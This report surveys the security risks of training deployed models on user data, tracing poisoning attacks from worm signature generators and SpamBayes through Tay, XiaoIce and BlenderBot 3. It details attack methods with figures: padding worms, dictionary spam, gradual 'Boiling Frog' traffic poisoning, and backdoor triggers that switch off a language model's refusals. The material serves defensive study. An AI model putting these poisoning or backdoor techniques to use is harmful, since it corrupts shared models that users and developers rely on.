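# Security risks of training a deployed model on data from its users

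## How a deployed model learns from its users, and where an attacker can enter

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on examples. Many developers train a model once, release it, and leave the weights unchanged until the next version. Under continual learning, the developer keeps updating the weights as new data arrive. Once a model is in public use, the obvious source of new data is its users. A spam filter can learn from the mail that people mark as junk, and a coding assistant can learn from the suggestions that programmers keep or delete. Anyone who can use such a service may therefore also be supplying some of its training data. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker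 wants.

Companies now commonly train models on their users' data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on their consumer chatbots' conversations by default. Since 24 April 2026, individual users of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, have had to opt out if they do not want GitHub to train on their data (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). How often the weights change can vary widely. One company may train its next model on a year of chats, while Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has retrained every few hours.

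### One update cycle

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle that Cursor runs for its coding model, Composer. The cycle starts when a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, answers requests and software on the user's machine records what the user does with the answers. GitHub lists what it may collect this way from Copilot: the text and code sent to the model, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the outputs a user accepted or modified, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

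The service then needs a rule for deciding which of these records to learn from and whether each one counts as a success or a failure. To study this step, Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a small experimental version of the whole loop. A language model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights attempted 30 simulated tasks a day, such as buying a product that fits a request, and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. Kongsilp tested three kinds of judge. The first had access to the true outcome, the second was the model grading its own work, and the third was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction and returned "yes", "no" or "unclear". A commercial service can seldom use the first kind because nobody tells it whether its answer was right. It has to infer this from what users say and do, which an attacker can choose in order to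 mislead it.

Next the developer updates the weights. The simplest way is to train the model to imitate the approved responses. Preference tuning makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Kongsilp's loop uses both methods but changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed, whereas Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights.

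Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of standard tests before deploying it, and deploys it only if they show no significant regression. Kongsilp also tests the model regularly, on fixed tasks that it never trains on, but a poor result doesn't stop an update from being used. Each day starts with whatever adapter the previous night produced.

The new checkpoint then writes the next answers that users react to. Jackson and colleagues try to train each model on data that the same model generated, because older data make training harder and raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This approach can also reinforce errors, because a new bad habit appears in the model's answers and users' reactions to those answers go into the next batch of training data.

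### What a user can and cannot dictate

Users take part directly in only the first step of the cycle. How far one user's influence extends depends on the channel and on how the developer's selection rule treats that user's input.

Attackers have the most freedom in the text of their messages, which can contain anything, including source code and documentation if the model is a coding assistant. But developers often train a chat model only on the response, with the user's message as context. The message then determines the context in which the model learns to give that response, including any unusual word that might later serve as a trigger. An attacker can also use the message to elicit a particular response, but the message can't make the service keep that response as a good example.

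Labels are the answers attached to a classifier's training examples, such as "spam" or "not spam". Sometimes the user supplies them. In malware detection, the attacker can usually submit a file but not its label, which comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls attacks under that restriction clean-label poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term slightly differently, for poison whose label a human reader would judge correct. A malicious file that an automatic labeller gets wrong meets only the first definition, so it helps to check which one a given result assumes.

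A rating conveys only approval or disapproval of a response that the model wrote. The rater cannot use it to insert a sentence into the training set, only to make an existing response more or less likely. But the rater also wrote the request, and controlling both the request and the rating gives them more influence over training than controlling either alone.

Praise typed into a conversation works much like a rating once a second model has interpreted it, but even sincere praise comes from an unusual sample of requests. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that praise was rare. The requests that drew it scored slightly higher for toxicity than random ones. In one collection, many of them were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, in which the user encouraged the model to go along.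 A service that reinforced whatever its users praised would reinforce some of these exchanges even without an attacker.

Corrections can convey much more, because the user may state what the answer should have been. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked two models to repair them, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The gains were also large on real conversations (70% to 89%, and 26% to 53%), but those figures are rough because people who checked the automatic scorer on these conversations agreed with it only weakly. The experiment tested rewritten answers and did not retrain the models. Still, if a model makes this much use of an honest correction, a plausible false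 one would probably affect it as much.

Automatic screening may not tell the two apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had solved the user's problem, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. The judge chose the answer that had solved the problem in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Many corrections also apply to only one person. For example, a user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe has not found a fault that matters to others. An automatic filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone asking the same question.

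The remaining signal is the user's behaviour. Cursor measures, among other things, whether the model's edits persist in the user's code. The user decides whether to keep or delete a suggestion, but the developer sets the reward for that choice, and the user may not know what it is. Faking the behaviour is presumably easy, since a person can accept bad code in a project that nobody will run.

In every channel, other users' data dilutes the attacker's. Cursor, for example, computes each update from billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and one person contributes only a tiny share of them. The share of training examples that the attacker controls is called the poisoning rate, and much of the research on poisoning is therefore about how low it can go before an attack stops working.

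### What attackers want from poisoned data

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by their aim. The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, so that people stop relying on it. An attacker who can only submit wrong labels may need a large share of the data to do this, and the damage tends to show up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, for instance so that a filter passes one sender's mail. An attacker who controls labels can do this simply by submitting several examples of the chosen kind with the wrong label. The attack can succeed with little change in overall accuracy, which is a large part of why Vassilev and colleagues rate these attacks as very hard to defend against.

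A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Backdoors require more of the attacker than the other kinds of attack, because someone has to put the trigger into an input after training. A public service removes most of that difficulty, because the person who planted the trigger can log in later and type it.

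All of these attacks alter the weights, so they can affect everyone who uses the model. Memory poisoning instead alters the notes that several chatbots now store about a user and consult in later conversations. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes attackers planting a false fact or instruction in these notes, which the assistant may act on weeks later. The false entry affects only the users or agents that draw on the same store, and deleting it removes the cause. Poisoned weights contain no single entry to delete, because the influence of one example is spread across many weights, so the developer must restore an older checkpoint or retrain on clean data.

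### Forgetting, and what repetition gives the attacker

A model that trains on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the extreme case in which training continues until it converges and developers take no countermeasures. In that case, the new data alone determine which facts the model retains, so whoever supplied the data would control those facts. Real updates are usually much gentler (Kongsilp's loop takes at most 40 training steps a night), and developers do take countermeasures.

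Regularisation penalises movement away from the old weights. In a common form the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ_old)²

where L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ_old its value before the update. Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength. With λ at zero nothing protects the old skills, and with λ very large the model hardly learns.

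Replay mixes stored old examples into each new round of training. Kongsilp's loop replays the 150 most recent training examples every night, so each example keeps its influence until newer ones displace it. For large language models, replay has become more practical than regularisation. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay methods, explains that regularisation needs a reliable estimate of Fᵢ for billions of weights, while replay only changes the data. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) also finds that regularisation is little used in these models because it is hard to tune and keep stable, and that replay, alongside added modules such as adapters, is the dominant approach.

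Neither remedy separates useful old knowledge from harmful old knowledge. Forgetting weakens the behaviour an attacker has planted along with everything else the model has learned. In federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model and send in their changes, Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors fade unless the attacker's devices keep taking part. A method that prevents forgetting may therefore also preserve the planted behaviour.

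*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between static and dynamic attackers. A static attacker fixes all the poisoned data before training begins and cannot learn whether it works in time to change it. A dynamic attacker keeps taking part, watching how the model changes and choosing the next poisoned example accordingly. When a service regularly updates its model on feedback from untrusted users, any of them can become a dynamic attacker by querying the model, sending some data, waiting for the next release and querying it again.

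Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, showed how little effort this can take. Their target was an intrusion detector that raised an alarm when one common program launched another that it rarely launched. Each of 247 computers sent in a day's launch counts, and a central server merged them into a shared model and sent it back. The attacker controlled one of these computers and could use the current model to calculate how many fake launches to report so that the next version would treat a suspicious pair of programs as normal. The calculated number worked in only about half of the trials, because the other computers' reports had meanwhile shifted the model. Adding 20% to it worked every time. Where one of the two programs was not especially common, a few hundred or a few thousand fake launches were enough, compared with an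 average of about 91,000 genuine ones per machine. A chatbot user has no copy of the model to inspect, so the experiment is better evidence of how much such access helps an attacker than of what an ordinary user could do.

Training on failed attempts can also make a model fail more often, which adds more failures to its later training data. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the judge mistook users' polite resignation for approval, and three of five two-week runs collapsed after the first night's training on those failures. Across 97 such runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to end worse (a rank correlation of −0.81). No one was attacking these models. An attacker could also have chosen which failures to thank the model for.

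### Who sends the data

How much this matters in practice depends on who may contribute data. Contribution policies range from accepting only vetted sources, whose identity or reliability the developer has checked beforehand, to open submission, where anyone able to use the service can add data points to training and one person may open many accounts. GitHub has moved Copilot towards open submission, first using interaction data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, and then adding individual subscribers and free users. It excludes business and enterprise customers, and King and colleagues found this exclusion typical of chatbot developers. The exclusion makes sense for confidentiality but is awkward for security, because it removes the paying organisations that a provider can identify most easily. Vetting also has limits, since a vetted source can still be compromised. The 247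 computers in Kirichenko's experiment were known machines, and the attack needed only one of them to be compromised.

Most bad data probably come from people who mean no harm. Kongsilp simulated customer service in which customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. Of the lessons drawn from their reactions, 80% came from failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The reader of those reactions had understood them correctly, but the customers did not know the assistant had failed. Trolls deliberately corrupt a model for amusement, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and activists do it in protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported in August 2026 on a growing online movement that aims to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading material. Competitors have a reason to degrade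 a rival's product or skew its recommendations, but Vassilev and colleagues name no competitor in the real incidents they list.

Criminals have the steadiest motive because they can make money when a model misclassifies their email or software. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers around 2016 sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let later malicious messages through. In another case, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that whole family of malware. Both attacks relied on the target continuing to learn from whatever data it received.

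## 2006 to 2012: spam filters and intrusion detectors retrained on hostile traffic

Security software had this problem early because some of its training data comes from attackers. Spammers change their wording, so a spam filter's owner has to retrain it on recent mail, much of which comes from spammers. Intrusion detectors, which monitor a network for attacks, also need retraining because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the programs people run. Anyone who can send data to the network can add to the detector's training data.

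Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) pointed out in *Paragraph* that researchers usually designed and tested learning algorithms for examples from an indifferent source, such as nature, or from a helpful teacher who picks examples to speed up the learning. A security filter instead learns from what they called a "malicious teacher", an attacker who picks examples to mislead it.

### Worms that carry misleading clues

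Newsome and colleagues studied worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A worm's author can scramble most of its bytes from copy to copy, but a few have to stay the same because they trigger the flaw that lets the worm in. A system called Polygraph used these fixed bytes to write signatures automatically. Its simplest version collected copies of a worm, kept the byte strings that occurred in every copy, and blocked any later message containing all of them.

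The attack pads the worm with useless strings that Polygraph will mistake for necessary ones. Suppose there are α of them and each copy of the worm carries each string with probability p. Once Polygraph has seen s copies, any given string has turned up in all of them with probability pˢ, so about αpˢ useless strings end up in the signature. A new copy escapes unless it happens to carry every one of these, and the expected share of copies that escape is

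1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature still contains about 242 useless strings after 100 copies and misses 70% of new copies. The padding adds very little to the attack. The researchers fitted 400 two-byte strings into 800 bytes of filler that a real attack on a web server needed anyway. The miss rates they measured agreed with the formula.

A second version of the attack does not rely on chance. Every copy starts out carrying all 400 strings, and the worm leaves out one more string whenever a new signature appears, which makes its author a dynamic attacker. Each signature is therefore useless on the day it comes out, until the strings run out.

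To measure the effect of the delay, Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the defender watched 1,000 addresses. They assumed that if the worm carried no useless strings, Polygraph would need five copies to generate a correct signature. By then the worm had infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. When the worm dropped the strings one at a time, it infected 330,000, and the random version with p = 0.999 infected 305,000. The simulation favored the defender, because each new signature reached every computer instantly.

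Careful labelling does not defend against these attacks, because every example that misled Polygraph was a real worm with the correct label. An attacker who writes the worms can also choose which irrelevant features they share. Careful labelling does stop an easier kind of attack, in which innocent messages get into the set of worm examples. Some security tools can label very reliably by watching whether a message takes over the program that receives it.

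Polygraph also had a statistical version, which scored each string by how much more often it occurred in worms than in innocent traffic. The padding tricks did not work on it, so the researchers designed another attack. They looked for strings that tend to occur together in some uncommon but legitimate kind of message, and put a random selection of them into each copy of the worm. A legitimate message of that kind contains the whole set and can therefore score as more suspicious than the worm. The defender must then either let the worm through or block those messages too, and collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help.

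A rival system, Hamsa, did much better than Polygraph against the random padding, missing only 5% of new copies where Polygraph missed 70%. Newsome and colleagues thought that an attacker who could also slip false examples into Hamsa's training pool might still delay it. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, derived lower bounds on how quickly any system that extracts patterns in this way can reach a correct signature against an adversary. The more promising remedy in *Paragraph* was to run the vulnerable program and observe which parts of the message caused the break-in, because padding has no effect on that.

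### A spam filter that learns to block real mail

Newsome and colleagues suggested that spam filters had the same weakness. For example, a spammer could fill messages with phrases from job-offer letters to make the recipient's filter more likely to mark real offers as spam. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In its scenario, an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and the organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam.

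SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in the two kinds of mail:

score = (share of spam containing the word) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Word scores range from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most indicative words in a message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

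The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09 before the adjustment for rare words, which makes it good evidence that a message is genuine. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages. Its score rises to 0.68, and it counts against any message that uses it. The score of a word found in half of all legitimate messages would hardly change. But the filter relies heavily on less common words to tell real mail from spam, and a dictionary contains nearly all of them.

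Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers thought most people would get no benefit from the filter at that error rate. Users would either switch it off or start searching their junk folders, and would see more spam in both cases, which would suit the spammer.

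The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so even at 1% the attacker had written most of the text in the training set. A limit on message length would presumably have made this attack much harder. Still, Nelson and colleagues reasonably observed that an administrator is more likely to notice the number of messages than the amount of text.

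An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. In the paper's example, a contractor tries to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival, its staff and its products. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 other messages plus 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the words the attacker missed fall only slightly.

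### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how a new message affects the filter before adding that message to the training set. They drew 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from mail the filter already had. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compared the two on the test messages. They repeated this with five different draws and rejected the new message if it caused too many extra mistakes on average. One message among 21 can have a visible effect that it would never have among 10,000.

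In a first trial with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, RONI caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Training the small filter on a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages it classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap between the two figures isn't wide, and Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary.

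RONI failed completely against the attack on a single email. That attack affects a message that has not arrived yet, and none of the 50 test messages resemble it, so RONI could not distinguish the poisoned spam from other spam. Any test that measures average performance on old data has the same problem. A defender would have to guess the attacker's target and add similar examples to the test set.

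The researchers also tried moving the filter's two cut-off points after each round of training, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all mail but doesn't change their ranking. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, it also put almost all the spam in the "unsure" category.

### When the attacker supplies the label too

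The attacker in these experiments could only add messages labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that attack messages labelled as legitimate could do more, by helping spam reach the inbox. A webmail service's "not spam" button lets any user, including a spammer, apply that label.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described this happening to Gmail. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account comes from inside Google and is better evidence than a laboratory attack that people try this. He does not say how many false reports there were or whether any attempt changed what the filter let through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system for senders, so skewing one component might not have been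 enough. Among other precautions, Bursztein advised that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large fraction of the training data.

### Moving a detector a little at a time

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like, without labels, and raises an alarm at anything too different. This lets it catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But because it learns from traffic, an attacker can try to change what it treats as normal.

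*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between cities. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, and a statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation. The detector treats those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them.

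PCA picks out the traffic patterns that vary most, and an attacker can exploit this. Someone who plans to flood a target can first send bursts of junk traffic along the same route. The bursts add variation there, and at the next retraining PCA may treat that route's fluctuations as normal. The flood then deviates less from the normal patterns and is less likely to set off the alarm.

A large burst of junk traffic could itself cause an alarm, so a patient attacker adds a little in the first week and somewhat more each week after that, while the detector retrains on recent traffic. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes this slow attack, which the researchers named "Boiling Frog". Each increase is small relative to the traffic the model was last trained on, but growth of 10% a week, for instance, multiplies the junk by about 2.6 in ten weeks. Comparing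 each new model only with the previous one would be a weak check, because no single step is large.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested three poisoning schemes and found that moderate amounts of junk traffic greatly improved the attacker's chance of escaping detection. Keeping more of the patterns that PCA finds did not help the defender. Their defence replaced PCA with a more robust method that is less influenced by a minority of extreme measurements, which made poisoning much less effective. The defence therefore depends on most of the detector's traffic being honest.

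### How far a limited share of the traffic can move the model

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, expressed that dependence as a formula. They chose one of the simplest detectors, which turns each message into a point in space and tracks the average, or centre, of the points it has accepted. It accepts only new points within a fixed distance r of the centre, and each accepted point shifts the centre slightly.

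The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious message that lies outside this ball. The best move is to send a harmless message that falls just inside the edge, on the side facing the malicious one. The detector accepts the harmless message, and the centre moves a little towards the malicious one. The attacker repeats this until the ball covers the malicious message. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the exact state of the detector throughout, so their results hold for a dynamic attacker.

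Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the target, in multiples of the radius r, and n the number of points in the original training set. If the detector never discards old data and the attacker sends i points with no honest traffic in between, D can be at most ln(1 + i/n). If the detector keeps only n points' worth of data, to follow changes in normal traffic, then D = i/n. Moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19n points in the first case and only 3n in the second. Discarding old data therefore makes large shifts much easier for the attacker. It makes little difference to small shifts, and the real attacks that the researchers tested needed a shift of less than a fifth of a radius.

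Honest traffic changes the result completely. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, which is the poisoning rate, and otherwise from ordinary users, whose messages still average out at the original centre. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The expected change at each step is

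(1/n) × [ν − (1 − ν)D]

The movement stops when the two terms balance, at D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With half of the traffic, the limit is one radius. To move the centre by D, an attacker needs a share ν = D/(1 + D) of the traffic.

There is a gap in this argument, which Kloft and Laskov went on to close. As the centre moves, some honest messages fall outside the ball. The detector rejects them, they stop pulling it back, and the attack speeds up. The researchers therefore added a brake: if the share of honest messages that the detector rejects goes above a set level α, the system returns to a safe earlier state. The limit on the average shift then becomes

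D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% of the traffic and α at 0.5%, this comes to about 0.058 radii, slightly above the earlier limit. The brake requires the operator to know how many honest messages the detector is rejecting. Kloft and Laskov suggested estimating this by holding new data back for a period such as 24 hours before training on it.

They checked the theory on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 known attacks against web software. According to the formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In simulations, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16% for the hardest attack, and failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6% for the easiest. The researchers expected the amount of traffic required to deter attackers, since 5% of all requests is a lot to generate on a busy website, but it may be very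 little on a quiet one.

The guarantee covers one simple detector and assumes that the average of honest traffic stays the same, although changes in that average are the usual reason for retraining. The formula also takes the attacker's share as given and does nothing to keep it low. Later certificates are meant to give similar guarantees for other kinds of model.

An attacker's share of 5% cannot be assumed safe for other systems, since 1% of the messages was enough to ruin SpamBayes. This is partly because a single example had more influence on SpamBayes than on the centroid detector. The centroid detector rejects any point outside its ball, so no single message can move the centre by more than 1/n of a radius, whereas one email could change the scores of 90,000 words in SpamBayes. Correct labels would not have prevented either attack, and the attacker's share of the data is a poor guide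 to the risk unless the influence of each example is limited.

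## 2016 to 2022: chatbots that learned from the public

Many of the people who attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 just wanted to see what they could make it say, whereas spammers and worm authors attack learning systems to evade detection. Tay's attackers needed no technical skill, and because Tay answered in public, they could see at once whether a trick had worked. Six years later, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it meant to improve using conversations with the public. By then, Meta's researchers assumed that some users would be hostile and were trying to work out whose data the model should learn from.

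### Tay's first day

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, to the public on Twitter and two messaging apps. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft said at the launch that it had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay had prepared replies for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, some of which praised Hitler.

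Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, gave the company's account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch. His team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It then chose Twitter to reach a much larger group, expecting Tay to improve with more interaction. Within 24 hours, Lee wrote, some users had mounted a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack. Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

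When Microsoft apologized for its chatbot Tay, it did not say what its oversight had been, as Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. A spokesperson had already, and vaguely, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The AI Incident Database later traced the coordination to a post on the message board 4chan that linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with abuse. Microsoft did not publish how Tay learned from users or how the attack worked.

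### Copying on command, and learning

Tay would tweet whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) looked through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied this way. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) called the command a poorly conceived piece of programming and part of the problem. A program can copy text without any change to its weights, so the copied tweets alone are not evidence of data poisoning. Removing the command or filtering its output would have stopped them.

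Other offensive tweets came without the command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. The Verge thought Tay was learning from some of what users told it. That may be right, but Tay had also learned from public text before its release, and a program that recombines phrases could have produced this sentence without any influence from trolls. Within 15 hours, Tay had also contradicted itself, calling feminism a cult and saying that it loved feminism.

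The harm that abusive users could do also depended on how Tay used the conversations it recorded. If it used each person's record only when talking to that person, abuse would mostly have affected the abuser's own conversations, much as memory poisoning affects only those who share a store of notes. If the records fed a model that everyone shared, a few thousand trolls could have changed Tay's answers to strangers. A screenshot of a single tweet doesn't show which of these happened, and it may not show whether the tweet followed a repeat command.

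MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, says that Tay did learn from the trolls. Its case study, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes attackers using the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, after which Tay produced the same kind of language unprompted in conversations with innocent users. An earlier MITRE catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, had already listed the incident as "Tay Poisoning" on its *Case Studies Page*. Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that it had helped create that catalogue, which gives the poisoning account some weight. But the case study rests on public reports, and nobody outside Microsoft has been able to check it against Tay's training data. Trolls certainly exploited the repeat command, and they probably also affected what Tay learned, though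 the public evidence for that effect is thin.

### XiaoIce also reused its users' conversations

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. It had released a chatbot called XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and Lee wrote that its success made the team wonder whether something similar would work in a very different culture. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that XiaoIce had an audience of more than 660 million people in five countries.

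By May 2018, XiaoIce had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its own chats with users. About 70% of its answers came directly from this store. The software searched for past exchanges that resembled the new message, ranked the replies and sent one of them. XiaoIce also had a neural network, trained on the same kind of data, that wrote new replies. An attacker who could get text into the store could therefore have influenced both the retrieved replies and the newly written ones.

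Before a pair entered the store, software tagged it with details such as topic and emotional tone. A filter then kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's fixed character, a sympathetic 18-year-old with a sense of humour, and removed inappropriate content, personal information and misspelt text. This was stricter than screening for offensive replies, since it also excluded harmless ones that were out of character.

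The filter may have spared XiaoIce from Tay's fate, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how much hostile text it caught, or whether anyone organised an attack on XiaoIce as 4chan's users did on Tay. The two chatbots also had different audiences on different platforms. Reusing the public's conversations evidently does not have to ruin a chatbot, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the users.

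### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and let any adult in the United States talk to it. The largest version had 175 billion weights, could search the internet and kept notes on each conversation. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, a menu offered reasons such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude", and the chatbot might then ask what it should have said instead. Meta planned to train new versions on these data and to release the conversations so outside researchers could study them.

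The paper's title describes BlenderBot 3 as an agent that "continually learns", but according to a footnote, Meta would train it in successive large batches, not during conversations. Trolls therefore could not change the weights within an afternoon, and the researchers had time to examine the data before training. During conversations, a separate safety classifier checked both the user's messages and the bot's, and BlenderBot 3 changed the subject if one was flagged. This protected the user but didn't determine which conversations were fit for training.

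Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, rate a sample of users' messages to the chatbot. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages bad, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, which is roughly one message in eight overall. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. Users' ratings of the chatbot were also somewhat unreliable. Crowdworkers agreed with 70% of their thumbs up and 79% of their thumbs down. Some of the disagreement may have been due to malice and some to taste, a question the researchers left to later work. They warned that their methods for detecting bad teaching would not be perfect, and that nobody should deploy a retrained model before studying how the new data had affected its safety.

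*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users in a small trial before the launch, who arrived through a few advertisements, were far less hostile and set off the safety classifier less often than those who came after the press covered the launch. Many of the later users came to argue about divisive politics or to ask about Meta and its chief executive. People who join a pilot are a poor sample of the users who come after news coverage, so a developer who estimates the share of bad data from a pilot will probably set it too low. Microsoft's user studies may have misled the company in this way.

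### Simulated helpers and trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Meta, examines which contributors of training data to trust. The researchers called honest contributors "helpers" and the rest "trolls", a label that covers careless people as well as malicious ones. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, measures how well a classifier learns to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones when trolls supply some of the training data.

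The messages in SafetyMix are real and the trolls are simulated. Ju and colleagues started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled for an earlier project, about 10% of them unsafe. For half of the collection, the writers had tried to make the messages hard to classify, for example by being offensive without using any offensive words. The researchers drew 200 messages for training and shared them among simulated users at about ten each, which makes around 20 users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls of one type:

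- Standard trolls sent ordinary messages and reversed 80% of the labels.
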